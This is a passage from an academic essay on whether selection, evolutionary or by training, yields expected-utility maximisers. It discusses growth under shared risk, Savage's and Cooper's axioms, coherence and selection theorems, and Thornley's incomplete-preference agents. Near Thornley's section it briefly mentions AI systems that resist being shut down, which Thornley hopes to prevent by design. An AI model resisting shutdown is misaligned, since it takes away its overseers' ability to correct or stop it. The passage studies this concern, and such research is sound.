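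They turn to experiments that Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino reported in 2024. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. If it missed the stack, she earned a fixed amount per box, and if it hit, she earned nothing. Someone who simply maximised her average earnings would stack 25. Each subject did this once alone and once in one of three social versions:

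- In the first version, her choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, and a single laser fired at them all.
- In the second, she chose only for herself, but could see the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser.
- In the third, her stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to lose when the others won.

For any given stack height, a subject's own chances were the same in every version, so an expected-utility maximiser who cared only about her own earnings would make the same choice in each. Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when working alone, and fewer in both versions where they would win or lose with the others. The second version makes it unlikely that they were merely reluctant to gamble on other people's behalf. In the third, they stacked slightly more than when alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that they were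 simply copying the stacks they saw.

The effect is in the direction Robson's model predicts, but it is small. If utility is earnings raised to the power r, the average estimate of r was 0.738 when subjects chose only for themselves, and it fell by 0.0118 when they chose for everyone. For a person with the average r, that amounts to a difference of about a fifth of a box. Robson and Robalino compare the effect to the gap in risk aversion between men and women. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike sharing bad luck than that selection gave them this dislike, because someone who had learned to care about her earnings relative to other people's could behave the same way. Robson and Orr (2021) suggest that an evolved aversion to aggregate risk may also help explain why people invest less in shares than their caution in other choices would imply.

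### Which axioms follow from growth

In the nesting example, expected utility fails when individuals randomise separately. Under shared risk, the lineage grows by a factor of 2.2 on high ground and 2.0 by the river. By the independence axiom, high ground should also beat a coin toss between the two. It does if a single toss settles where the whole population nests, because the lineage then grows by √(2.2 × 2.0) ≈ 2.10. But if each individual tosses her own coin, half of them nest in each place every spring. The lineage averages 3.1 offspring in dry springs and 1.6 in wet ones, so it grows by √(3.1 × 1.6) ≈ 2.23, which is more than the 2.2 from high ground alone.

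An individual nester's final chances, which are all that matter in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, are the same whoever tosses the coin, but the lineage grows at different rates. The axioms therefore fare differently under the two kinds of risk:

| Axiom, applied to an individual's own offspring | Independent risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | Hold, since each option has one average | Hold only if the description of an option includes which risks are shared |
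| Continuity | Holds | Fails if everyone may leave no offspring at once |
| Independence | Holds, since the population averages over its members | Fails if individuals can toss their own coins |

Continuity fails because a shared outcome of zero ends the lineage. Even if that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance per generation, the lineage eventually dies out, so no prize in the other generations makes the gamble better than a safe option in the long run. This matters less over realistic periods, since such a lineage would last a million generations on average.

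Some of the consistency in these results comes from the model's assumptions rather than from selection. Options have a fixed ranking only because the number of offspring from each does not depend on what other types do. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, growth does not rank them. The modeller also assumes that a type behaves the same way in every generation and passes its behaviour on exactly. As with the bandit, growth leads to consistent choices across all pairs of options only if each pair comes up often enough.

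### Cooper's derivation of Savage's axioms

William Cooper made the most ambitious attempt to derive the axioms from biology, in a 1987 article that presented decision theory as a branch of evolutionary theory. He started from Savage's axioms, which yield probabilities as well as utilities. In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage's sure-thing principle, which resembles independence, holds that if two acts have the same outcome as each other in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them.

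In *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, Cooper (2009) states his theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to Savage's postulates. According to Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, Cooper also holds that evolutionary pressures can explain even the logical standards by which people reason.

The fact that stable strategies obey the axioms does not by itself make the theorem circular, since stability is a claim about growth. The theorem's force depends on the conditions under which Cooper (2009) proves it, which he calls Model 1 in the book's *Appendix*. If outcomes are numbers of an individual's own offspring, those conditions have to exclude cases like the nesters with their own coins. "Always nest on high ground" and "nest by the river if my coin lands heads, and otherwise on high ground" have the same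 outcomes whenever the coin lands tails. The sure-thing principle therefore requires the choice between them to depend only on what happens on heads, where high ground is the better option, but selection favours the strategy that uses the coin.

Cooper knew about such cases, having described "adaptive coin-flipping" with Robert Kaplan in 1982. Brennan and Lo present their own result as a generalisation of it. Cooper's later paper *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* proposes that evolutionary theory should supply a more general theory of rationality than the classical one. That is a reasonable response, but it gives up the idea that biology supports Savage's axioms in general. The axioms hold where risks are independent, and elsewhere only if one redescribes the outcomes.

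In a passage that Schulz quotes, Cooper describes expected utilities as "hypothetical organismic fitness estimates", internal constructs that tend to track fitness. This goes further than his theorem, which concerns only as-if maximisers. Schulz grants that fitness and utility often rank options alike, but finds it highly doubtful that they do the same job in their respective sciences. Someone who believed they did both could argue that because variable offspring numbers lower fitness, people's utility functions must make them averse to risk. The example of the nesters gives a reason to resist that inference, because shared risk lowers the growth of a lineage, and the best response to it is a division of labour rather than caution in each member.

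Okasha instead thinks that evolution is most closely linked to theories that reject expected utility, such as the one that the economist Maurice Allais defended in 1952. Allais argued that people have two separate reasons to avoid a gamble: extra money may be worth less and less to them, or they may dislike risk itself. In an example Okasha borrows, a professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none. He doesn't mind risk, but he has no use for a second copy. Expected utility theory describes both reasons with the same utility curve. In evolution, the two effects are separate, because an animal may gain less and less from extra food, and its lineage may lose when its members share the same luck.

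The parallel is good, and Okasha adds that rats in experiments violate the independence axiom in much the same way people do. But he leaves open whether selection can explain the particular violations psychologists have found, and shared risk is only one possible cause.

McNamara's version of the growth formula, which Okasha uses to support the parallel, also implies that the probabilities produced by Savage's theorem can differ from the actual frequencies of events. McNamara showed that the best type behaves as if it maximised average offspring, but with probabilities distorted to give more weight to years that are bad for the whole population. An observer who saw the nesters use both sites might conclude that they were indifferent between them. If she took their utility to be the number of their own offspring, she could then work out their beliefs. For the river to match the other site's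 2.2 offspring, a dry spring must have a probability of 0.4, since 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. She would conclude that the nesters expect floods in 60 per cent of springs, although floods come in only half of them and the nesters may have no expectations at all.

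## Coherence arguments and selection theorems

When individuals share a risk, population growth favours consistent lineages whose members may look inconsistent one by one. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment that studies what agents are in general, usually argue for expected utility without mentioning growth. They look at what an inconsistent agent loses:

1. Selection removes agents that follow dominated strategies.
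2. An observer can represent any agent that avoids dominated strategies as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. So selection leaves agents that an observer can represent as expected-utility maximisers.

Even if it is sound, this argument establishes only as-if maximisation.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, treats the argument as one example of a larger programme. He proposes looking for results about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or the pursuit of profit will favour across a broad class of environments. He describes a kind of agent by its "type signature", which covers its parts, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. To establish a selection theorem, it is enough to prove that every strategy without the favoured form does worse than an available alternative,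 and the theorem need not mention selection.

Wentworth adds that such a theorem "typically assumes some parts of the type signature (often implicitly), and derives others". Coherence theorems derive a utility function and a probability distribution. They assume that the environment offers the agent bets with ready-made outcomes, and that the agent interacts with the environment only through those bets.

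### Where utility enters

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a draft summary beneath Wentworth's post that "non-dominated" could mean various things, such as never accepting bets that guarantee a loss of money. Wentworth replied that, as far as he knew, the term always means Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative does better in one respect and at least as well in all the others. He wrote that the measure in coherence theorems is "a single utility function over multiple worlds".

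Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows what this involves. Suppose a stallholder has to choose her stock before she knows the weather, and her utilities are as follows:

| Stock | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |
| Ice cream or umbrellas, on a coin toss | 5 | 5 |

Selling newspapers is a dominated strategy, because the coin toss is better in both kinds of weather. No belief about the weather could justify it either. If the chance of rain is p, ice cream has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) and umbrellas 10p, and one of these is always at least 5, while newspapers give only 4. If newspapers gave 6, no mixture of the other two would beat them in both kinds of weather, and they would be the best choice whenever the chance of rain was between 40 and 60 per cent. Wald's theorem generalises the example by showing that a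 policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every state of the world a positive chance.

The theorem therefore derives probabilities for a stallholder who may never have thought about the chance of rain, but it takes as given her utilities and the practice of averaging them when she tosses a coin. Suppose the numbers in the table are pounds and her utility is the square root of what she earns. Selling newspapers then has a utility of 2 in any weather, while the coin toss has a utility of (√10 + 0)/2, about 1.58, so selling newspapers is no longer dominated. We therefore cannot tell whether she follows a dominated strategy without first knowing her utility function.

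This argument isn't circular if it is meant to show that selection gives agents consistent beliefs, but it begs the question if it is meant to show that selection gives them utility functions. Anyone who doubts that the stallholder has a utility function has no way of deciding which of her strategies are dominated. Wentworth accurately describes what selection theorems assume and derive on this point, but people who cite the result often leave out what is assumed.

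Selection also doesn't act on the agent's own utilities. A moth that flies into a candle may be doing very well by its own measure. For the argument to work, "dominated" has to mean the same thing in both premises, and the obvious choice is to measure everything in offspring. If the numbers in the table are the average offspring of each type in each kind of weather, a type that sells newspapers will certainly lose ground to one that tosses coins. Wald's theorem then implies that the fastest-growing type acts as if it maximised average offspring under some set of probabilities. This is McNamara's result about the nesters, who acted as if dry springs had a probability of 0.4. The argument is no longer circular, but the "utility function" in its conclusion is just the number of offspring, which was already in the premises.

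### Measuring losses by a resource

Shah had earlier argued that coherence arguments do not by themselves imply goal-directed behaviour, the claim AI Impacts set out to answer. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he explained that he thought they needed an added assumption, for example that there is some resource "over which the agent has no terminal preferences", meaning one it does not value for its own sake. In his revised summary, he wrote that evolution will favour agents that don't lose resources for no gain.

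This helps with the drinker who paid three pennies and ended up with the tea she started with. She has lost nothing if she enjoys handing over pennies, but if she values them only for what they buy, she is worse off whatever she thinks of the drinks. An observer can count the pennies without knowing her utility function. For an animal, energy and time could take the place of money.

One can work out how much utility follows from the absence of such losses. Let a(i, j) be the most that someone would pay to swap item i for item j, with a negative number if she would have to receive money. Suppose that these amounts never change, and that around any circle of swaps they never add up to more than zero. Pick a starting item, and let u(j) be the largest total she would pay along any route from there to j. This total is finite because going round a circle never increases it. Adding a swap to the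 best route to i gives a route to j, so u(j) is at least u(i) + a(i, j), which means that

a(i, j) ≤ u(j) − u(i)

She never pays more for a swap than the utility she gains from it, measured in pennies. She therefore has a utility function, even though the premises were only about payments.

This condition is an inequality, so it allows behaviour that no utility function predicts. Suppose she would pay up to 2p to swap tea for coffee and would want at least 2p to swap back. She would pay up to 1p to swap coffee for cocoa, but would want at least 2p to swap back. No round trip can lose her money. If tea has a utility of 0, coffee has a utility of 2 and cocoa can have any utility from 3 to 4. At a price of 1.5p, she will neither swap coffee for cocoa nor swap back. A utility maximiser would do one or the other unless cocoa had a utility of exactly 3.5. She also refuses both swaps at 1.6p, which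 would require a utility of exactly 3.6, so no single utility for cocoa explains her behaviour at both prices.

Shah's assumption rules out circular preferences but does not show that she can compare every pair of options. It also does not yet cover lotteries, so it does not support the independence axiom.

### Thornley's counterexample

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in a 2023 post that there are no coherence theorems, and most of his case rests on completeness. He goes through the theorems people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's are representation theorems and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they constrain her beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem concerns domination, but applies only to agents whose preferences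 are already complete and transitive.

Shah answered that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some of its conditions. But the two agreed that the claim about dominated strategies is true of agents with complete and transitive preferences. The evolutionary argument therefore needs a separate defence of completeness.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job in Paris with moving costs paid (A), the same job without that payment (A-minus), and a job on a sheep farm (B). She prefers A to A-minus, but can't rank B against either. She isn't indifferent between A and B, because if she were, she would prefer B to A-minus. No utility function describes her, because having no preference between B and either Paris job would require u(B) = u(A) and u(B) = u(A-minus), but preferring A to A-minus requires u(A) to be greater than u(A-minus).

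She looks easy to exploit. She has an offer of A and swaps it for B, since she doesn't prefer A to B, then swaps B for A-minus, since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. She ends up paying her own moving costs for a job that had originally been offered with those costs covered.

Thornley points out that nothing in her preferences makes her do this. She can follow the rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps the farm. If she had never been offered A, she could still take either A-minus or B.

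The rule never forces her to act against a preference, provided she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down A and must choose between B and C. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if she had to take C because B was worse than A, even though C was worse than B. But then C would be worse than A too, so she would have seen that turning down A could only leave her worse off, and kept A. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which offers will come, and that she can reason backwards from the last one.

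The gap in the case for completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to show for each axiom that someone who violates it will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. According to Thornley, the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity depend on assuming completeness. Gustafsson also aims to establish what rationality requires, whereas an evolutionary argument must support a prediction about which agents will exist.

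Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to spread coherence arguments in AI safety, replied that he would complete the agent's preferences himself. If it has no preference between two goods, it shouldn't object when he swaps them in whichever direction helps him exploit it. This works against an agent that forgets what it has turned down, but not against the job-seeker, who objects to swapping B for A-minus because she gave up A.

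Yudkowsky then compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that avoids domination without looking like an expected-utility maximiser. The request is fair, and the job-seeker partly meets it, since she acts on a preference wherever she has one. But over a single series of offers she does look like a maximiser, because someone who liked the farm best would also have taken it and kept it. An observer could tell them apart only by watching her on separate occasions. She would sometimes choose A over B and sometimes B over A, as a maximiser who valued the two equally might, but she would also sometimes choose A-minus over B, which that maximiser never would.

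### Subagents and contracts

Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences himself. In a 2019 post, *Why Subagents?*, he argued that nobody can make a sure profit at the expense of a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market itself does not maximise a utility function. One can think of an agent with incomplete preferences in the same way, as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In the 2021 post, he linked this to internal state. If an agent's preferences depend on its condition, as the starlings' preferences depended on how much they had eaten, the theorem's conclusion changes from maximising one utility function to Pareto optimality over several. He thought coherence theorems fail for humans because the theorems' hidden assumptions are too strong.

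He later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and either of the others.

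Suppose that on 60 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat 60 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy ones. Now they sign a contract. David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni, and John gives up his on swapping mushroom for anchovy with a probability of two thirds:

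| Pizzas eaten, on average | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| With the contract | 20 | 40 | 40 |

They eat as much anchovy as before, but 40 of their pizzas are now pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both of them prefer. If John gives up his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee ranks pepperoni above the other two, which a utility function can treat as tied. Either way, the committee now acts like a single maximiser.

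Wentworth and Lorell argue, without a rigorous proof, that such an improvement is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Wentworth later allowed an exception for swaps that have no chance of being offered. They conclude that agents will tend to sign contracts, commit themselves or change their own preferences until a utility function fits them. *Crystal Healing*, another post on how expected-utility maximisers might form out of agents with incomplete preferences, treats the question as one for selection theorems. It places much of the content of coherence theorems in the money-pump arguments that people use to defend the theorems' axioms.

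Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents* that the veto causes the loss. A committee that looked ahead could accept a swap from mushroom to anchovy because it would see that it could then swap anchovy for pepperoni, so it would not need a contract. He proposed a broader version of his rule, under which an agent never follows a plan if another is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. Otherwise, the agent chooses as it likes.

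Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know what offers are coming. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that if the job-seeker gives up A for B, there is an even chance that she can later swap B for A-plus, a better version of A. She is therefore choosing between A and a gamble that gives her A-plus or B. Thornley argued that if she has no preference between A and that gamble, she does nothing wrong by keeping A.

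Another commenter felt that she would regret it. If she planned to take A-plus whenever she could, the gamble would sometimes give her something better than A, and otherwise something that she doesn't consider worse. One might therefore adopt the principle that an agent should prefer any gamble that is sometimes better than its alternative and never worse. Thornley rejects this principle because it leads in a circle. Let a fair coin decide between the prizes, and add B-minus and B-plus as slightly worse and better versions of B:

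- B is better than the gamble "B-minus on heads, A-plus on tails", since it wins on heads and she can't rank the two on tails.
- That gamble is better than A, since it wins on tails and she can't rank the two on heads.
- A is better than the gamble "A-minus on heads, B-plus on tails", for the same kind of reason.
- That gamble is better than B.

So B would be better than itself. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, finds the conflict under a weaker principle, that one shouldn't prefer an option to another that never does worse. It argues that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it respects this principle, and that the resulting money pump is more serious than the one for completeness. Thornley's agent avoids that pump only by giving up a principle that many people would find hard to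 deny. This counts against his view of rational choice, but whether the agent ends up with fewer offspring or less money depends on which gambles it meets.

Another commenter asked whether Thornley's rule completes an agent's preferences anyway, since every arbitrary choice limits what the agent may take later. Thornley accepted this, but thought the process might take a very long time or never finish, because the agent would first have to face a wide range of options. He also conceded that an agent has no obvious reason to protect the gaps in its preferences, since filling one would not lead it to do anything it now considers worse. He was looking for a way to keep the gaps because he hopes to use them to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

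### Who completes the preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or neural network training could complete an agent's preferences in advance, even if the agent itself never looks ahead. This version matters most here because it gives selection a role in completing the preferences. But selection acts on reproductive success, not on whether John and David both come out ahead, so it would favour the pizza contract only if pepperoni eaters left more offspring than mushroom eaters. If anchovy eaters left the most offspring, selection would favour David's tastes over John's and end the disagreement without compensating anyone.

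Thornley worked out a case in which completing the preferences achieves nothing. Suppose that an agent without foresight chooses A with probability p and otherwise B. In half of all cases, choosing B would have led on to A-plus, so an agent that chose A has missed something better. In the other half, choosing A would have led on to B-plus, so an agent that chose B has missed something better. Its chance of going wrong is

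0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. A designer who makes it always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't help. If the first kind of case comes up 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), and a designer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. An agent that looked ahead and kept its incomplete preferences would never go wrong. If foresight costs little enough, then, selection would favour foresight over completeness.

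### When an exploitable agent survives

Moreover, selection removes agents with dominated strategies only if the population contains a rival that avoids the loss, the situation that causes the loss arises, and the means of avoiding the loss do not reduce fitness more than the loss itself does.

Many inconsistencies do no harm because the situations that would make them harmful never arise. The forager whose choices among three foods formed a cycle collected more energy than any forager with a fixed ranking, because its environment never offered the swaps that would have led it back to the food it started with. A textbook money pump needs someone who offers the trades in the right order and collects the proceeds.

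Suppose that an animal does sometimes move in a circle between three nest sites, and that each time this costs it 2 per cent of its offspring. If it happens to one animal in ten, the type loses 0.2 per cent on average. A mutant with a consistent ranking of nest sites avoids the loss, but if the extra brain tissue costs it 0.5 per cent of its offspring, the mutant's line will shrink. In general, when a mistake costs a fraction s and arises with probability q, consistency at a cost of c pays only if

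c < q·s

A simpler mutation might outcompete both types. An animal that disliked returning to a nest site it had just left would stop circling but keep all its other inconsistencies.

Exploiters can evolve too, as cuckoos and other brood parasites have, but they depend on their victims, so exploitation becomes rarer as victims do. Suppose that the chance of meeting an exploiter equals x, the share of the population that is open to exploitation. Exploitable animals then lose an average of 2 per cent times x, and consistent ones lose 0.5 per cent regardless of x. The exploitable share shrinks when it is above a quarter and grows when it is below, because exploiters are then so scarce that being consistent loses more than it saves. Selection in this example settles on a population in which one animal in four still follows a dominated strategy.

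Traders should exploit inconsistency in markets more reliably, since they search for profit. Wentworth and Lorell observe that if a market's preferences are incomplete, a third party could arrange the missing contract and take a fee from the gains. They note that most economists deny that real markets act like a single maximiser, and ask why nobody has become rich by arranging such contracts. Perhaps doing so would cost more than it would earn, which is the same inequality with money in place of offspring.

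### Later selection theorems

Wentworth hoped for theorems with more realistic assumptions. In a review beneath the 2021 post, the commenter DragonGod welcomed the programme but noted that coherence theorems require preferences to stay fixed over time, not depend on the path taken, and cover every pair of options. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category, since some capable AI systems fit it poorly, and suggested asking more generally what optimisation produces. Another reviewer, Thomas Kwa, wrote about two years after the post that he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since.

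In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse, James Bell and Linda Linsefors proved results about how learning methods designed for bandit problems behave when the environment responds to the probability that the learner takes each action, as well as to the action it takes. Wentworth agreed that this was a selection theorem.

More recently, Nayebi (2026) proved several theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which he presents as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. They concern what an agent must know rather than its goals. He measures performance by regret, the proportion by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. He shows that if an agent's average regret over a suitable set of tasks is low, its choices must contain an approximate model of its environment.

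The tasks work like bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a hatch 70 per cent of the time. Before ten presses, a robot has to bet either that the hatch will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times, and it faces one such bet for every k from 0 to 10. The chance of at most 6 openings is 35 per cent and the chance of at most 7 is 62 per cent. A robot that bets well therefore chooses "more" for the seven values from 0 to 6 and "at most" for the rest. An observer who sees only the bets can estimate the hatch's chance of opening as

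(7 − ½)/10 = 0.65

With a hundred presses per bet, the same method gives 0.695.

The robot doesn't have to bet perfectly. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the robot takes the wrong side one time in ten. It then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8, or 7.5 per cent. A robot with less than 7.5 per cent regret on this bet must take the wrong side less than one time in ten. Low regret therefore limits mistakes on every bet that isn't close, so the observer's estimate stays roughly right. Earlier results of this kind required an agent to do well on every task, while Nayebi's require it to do well only on average.

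These theorems avoid the fault in the argument from dominated strategies because the tester can observe success. Whether the hatch opened more than six times doesn't depend on the robot's utility function. But Nayebi takes the goals as given and derives no utility function from them. He also assumes low regret rather than showing that training or natural selection achieves it.

The conclusion also depends on the tasks. If each bet covered only one press, the robot would need to know only whether the hatch opens more than half the time, and always betting that it will open would be perfect. Nayebi proves a similar result about memory. Suppose the hatch usually opens if a lamp flashed a minute ago and usually stays shut if it didn't. A robot that has forgotten the lamp must bet the same way in both cases, so low regret requires it to remember. If the lamp made no difference to any bet, selection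 would not favour that memory. The job-seeker's rule also depends on memory, and selection would give her a record of the jobs she had turned down only if forgetting them had reduced her ancestors' reproductive success.

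## From acting like a maximiser to being one

Training can favour a robot that remembers the lamp, because forgetting it leads to worse bets. But if two inner mechanisms lead to the same actions and use the same resources, selection cannot favour one over the other. Most selection arguments establish only that the survivors behave as if they maximised something. A defender needs a further argument about mechanisms to show that selection also produced substantive utility, which is a quantity inside the agent that drives its choices.

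### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. A tube contains balls of different sizes and a series of sieves, each with smaller holes than the one above. The smallest balls are all green, and the rest are other colours. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls fell through due to their size, not their colour.

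In the same way, animals with utility functions may survive because they eat the right food, and any other mechanism that made them eat it would have worked as well. There is selection for a utility function only if some competitors lack one and do worse as a result.

Suppose finches feed each morning either in the trees or on the ground. On warm mornings the trees buzz with insects and yield 12 units of food, while the ground yields 8. On cold mornings the trees are quiet and yield only 4. Some finches have a lookup table with two fixed responses, going to the trees if it is warm and to the ground if it is cold. Others use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores most of the information. They go to the trees if they hear buzzing and otherwise stay on the ground. The rest are planners, which estimate the food in each place and go where there is more.

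| Morning | Trees yield | Ground yields | Lookup table gets | Heuristic gets | Planner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, buzzing | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cold, quiet | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cold, buzzing | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Warm, buzzing, grain on the ground | 12 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

If the finches' ancestors met only the first two kinds of morning, all three types did equally well, and an observer could not have told them apart. If a planner's larger brain used 0.1 units of food a morning, planners would have had about 1 per cent fewer offspring. After 100 generations, their numbers relative to the other finches would have fallen by nearly two thirds.

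Spilled grain gives a planner 8 extra units, so the larger brain is a net benefit if grain appears on more than one morning in eighty. But if grain kept appearing, a finch with one additional response, "eat spilled grain", would get the same food with a smaller brain. Planning keeps its advantage only if new situations keep arising that no stored response covers.

Sterelny points out in *From fitness to utility* that biologists apply the same kind of optimisation model to animals whose behaviour is produced by very different mechanisms. Salmon put everything into one breeding attempt and then die, which is their best strategy because they would be unlikely to survive a second river journey. Sterelny attributes this to past selection on the population, and suspects that salmon in safe streams would behave the same way. Among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, women space their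 births widely because a mother cannot care for a second child until the first can travel unaided. These women adjust to their circumstances within a lifetime. Sterelny therefore takes the models to describe reliable dispositions to behave rather than thinking.

Sterelny also describes two human mechanisms, calculated self-interest and feeling, that can produce similar behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. In a small foraging band, a calculating egoist would probably have cooperated, because people met constantly, knew what others were doing and could exclude cheats. Someone who cooperated and punished cheats out of feeling would have behaved in much the same way. In the larger societies of the past 10,000 years, cheats have had more opportunities, so the two types would more often act differently. Sterelny thinks that natural selection may have had to work with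 the feelings, because our ancestors were "hot-headed great apes" with poor impulse control.

However, it is hard to say which environments are new. Koliofotis doubts that each adaptive behaviour has only one psychological trait behind it, and also points out that different traits evolved under different pressures. A modern city may still contain the features that shaped one trait but lack those that shaped another.

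### Storing values instead of responses

The best argument for inner values starts from conditions that vary unpredictably. Suppose an animal's best action depends on 20 yes-or-no features of its surroundings, such as whether it is raining and whether a rival is near. These can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and a lookup table would need a response for each. Even an animal that met 20 new combinations a day for ten years would meet only 73,000 of them, or about 7 per cent. A mistake in any one response would therefore affect few lives, and selection would correct it very slowly.

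If each feature adds to or subtracts from the value of an action separately, the animal can instead store a weight for each feature, add up the weights that apply to each action, and take the action with the highest total. With five possible actions, 100 weights replace a million responses. Each weight matters in many situations, so selection can correct it much faster, and the animal can respond sensibly to a combination of features that none of its ancestors met.

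Like Robson's argument about the resources needed to store instincts, this one is not circular. If its premises are true, there is selection for stored values in Sober's sense. But several conditions must hold at once. Situations must vary in more ways than a short list of responses could cover, and the animal must have reliable information about which situation it is in. The time and energy used to work out an action must reduce fitness less than the mistakes it prevents would, which is doubtful when a hawk is diving at the animal. The values must also remain good guides to fitness as situations change. If the effect of rain depended in a different way on each of the other features, 100 weights would not be enough.

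### Heuristics as rivals

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have challenged the assumption that an animal with reliable information does best to weigh all of it. Someone using take-the-best, one of their heuristics, compares two options on one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. She chooses as soon as a clue favours one option and ignores the remaining clues. For example, she might judge which of two German cities is larger by first checking whether either is the capital. If neither is, she might check whether only one has a team in the top football league, and if so, choose that city.

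In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this heuristic with multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every clue a weight, on 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. When experience is limited, some of regression's weights reflect accidents in the data. A simple rule can therefore predict better even if computation takes no time or energy.

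These results concern judgements of fact, but an animal could choose its food in the same way, and an observer could still describe it as a maximiser. If the animal uses three clues, the observer could give them weights of 4, 2 and 1. A food with only the first clue scores 4 and a food with only the other two scores 3, so take-the-best always selects the food with the higher total. The animal therefore has representational utility, even though it never adds up the weights.

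Other heuristics do not compare options at all. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He reaches the right place without working out where the ball will land or ranking the places he could run to.

An animal with many heuristics also needs a way to choose among them. A fixed trigger for each would be enough in familiar circumstances. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn which strategy to use from the rewards each has brought. If they are right, people store values for strategies instead of foods. So the evidence for heuristics counts against a brain that weighs everything, but is compatible with one that stores some values and consults them occasionally.

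### Why inner preferences might evolve

The philosopher David Spurrett offers a different reason for inner values in *The Descent of Preferences*. He treats preferences as real inner states that represent the expected values of actions or situations, and argues that they help an animal use its limited capacities efficiently. An animal with one mouth and one set of legs cannot drink and flee at once, so it needs some way to choose between them.

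Suppose that a rustle near a waterhole means a 5 per cent chance of death for a zebra that stays. A zebra that leaves without drinking loses 2 per cent of its future offspring if it is mildly thirsty and 10 per cent if it is very thirsty. If the two states are equally common, a zebra that always flees loses 6 per cent on average and one that always stays loses 5. A zebra that compares thirst and danger on a common scale leaves when mildly thirsty and stays when very thirsty, and loses 3.5. A rule such as "flee unless very thirsty" does just as well here. But hunger, cold, mates and young would each require more exceptions, and exceptions to those, so the case for a common scale grows stronger the more needs the animal has.

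Armin Schulz argues in *Efficient Cognition* (2018) that creatures can save cognitive resources by consulting representations of their circumstances and goals instead of storing a reaction to everything they perceive. They can also adjust more easily. If a fruit becomes poisonous, an animal that stores the fruit's value needs to change one number, whereas an animal that stores fifty responses to the fruit has to change them all. Schulz accepts that deciding this way takes time and attention, so his account predicts that creatures will use it for some decisions and rely on reflexes for others.

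Neither account assumes a maximiser, and both make it plausible that brains store values. But a creature could store values for some choices without having a single utility function that covers all of them.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, suggest that feelings came before prediction because an animal can act on a feeling without memory or learning. They simulated Samuelson and Swinkels's model, in which a taste for an action compensates for mistaken beliefs about its effect on reproduction. The simulated creatures passed on their tastes with small mutations. When tastes evolved before predictions, the actions the creatures liked were consistently the ones that helped them reproduce.

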